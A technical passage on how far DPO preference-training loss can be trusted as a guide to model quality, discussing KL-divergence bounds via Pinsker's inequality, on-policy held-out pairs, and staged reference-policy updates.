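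The loss is also more informative when the policy has stayed close to the reference policy, because little probability can then have moved to unlisted responses. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the probability of any set of responses can have changed by at most 10 percentage points on average. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points, and from 2 nats upwards the inequality rules out nothing. Song and colleagues' DPO policies had divergences of 49 to 69 nats, so this guarantee covers only very light training. The early part of Chen and colleagues' runs suggests that the loss can be a reasonable guide somewhat beyond the range the guarantee covers.

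A developer can estimate the divergence from a sample of the policy's own responses, without any labels. It makes sense to report this estimate alongside the loss, because when two runs have similar losses, the one that has moved much further from the reference policy has had more opportunity to shift probability to responses outside the data.

Sampling the held-out pairs from the current policy further strengthens the link between loss and quality. In the third row of the "No" and "Never" example, the loss on the original pairs was 0.127. About 35% of pairs sampled from that policy would compare "No" with "Yes". If raters preferred "No", the loss on each of those pairs would be 4.0, and the developer would see the problem at once. Zhang and Ranganath's counterexample proves that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, even on pairs that include the policy's own responses.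 But with such pairs, any response that the policy writes most of the time affects the loss.

Another option is to move the reference policy closer to the data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, and using the resulting model as DPO's reference policy, gave the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy of the approaches compared. Splitting the preference data into three parts and updating the reference policy between them improved the model's performance over a single stage of DPO. Each update resets the loss to 0.693, so a developer can compare losses within a stage but not between stages.
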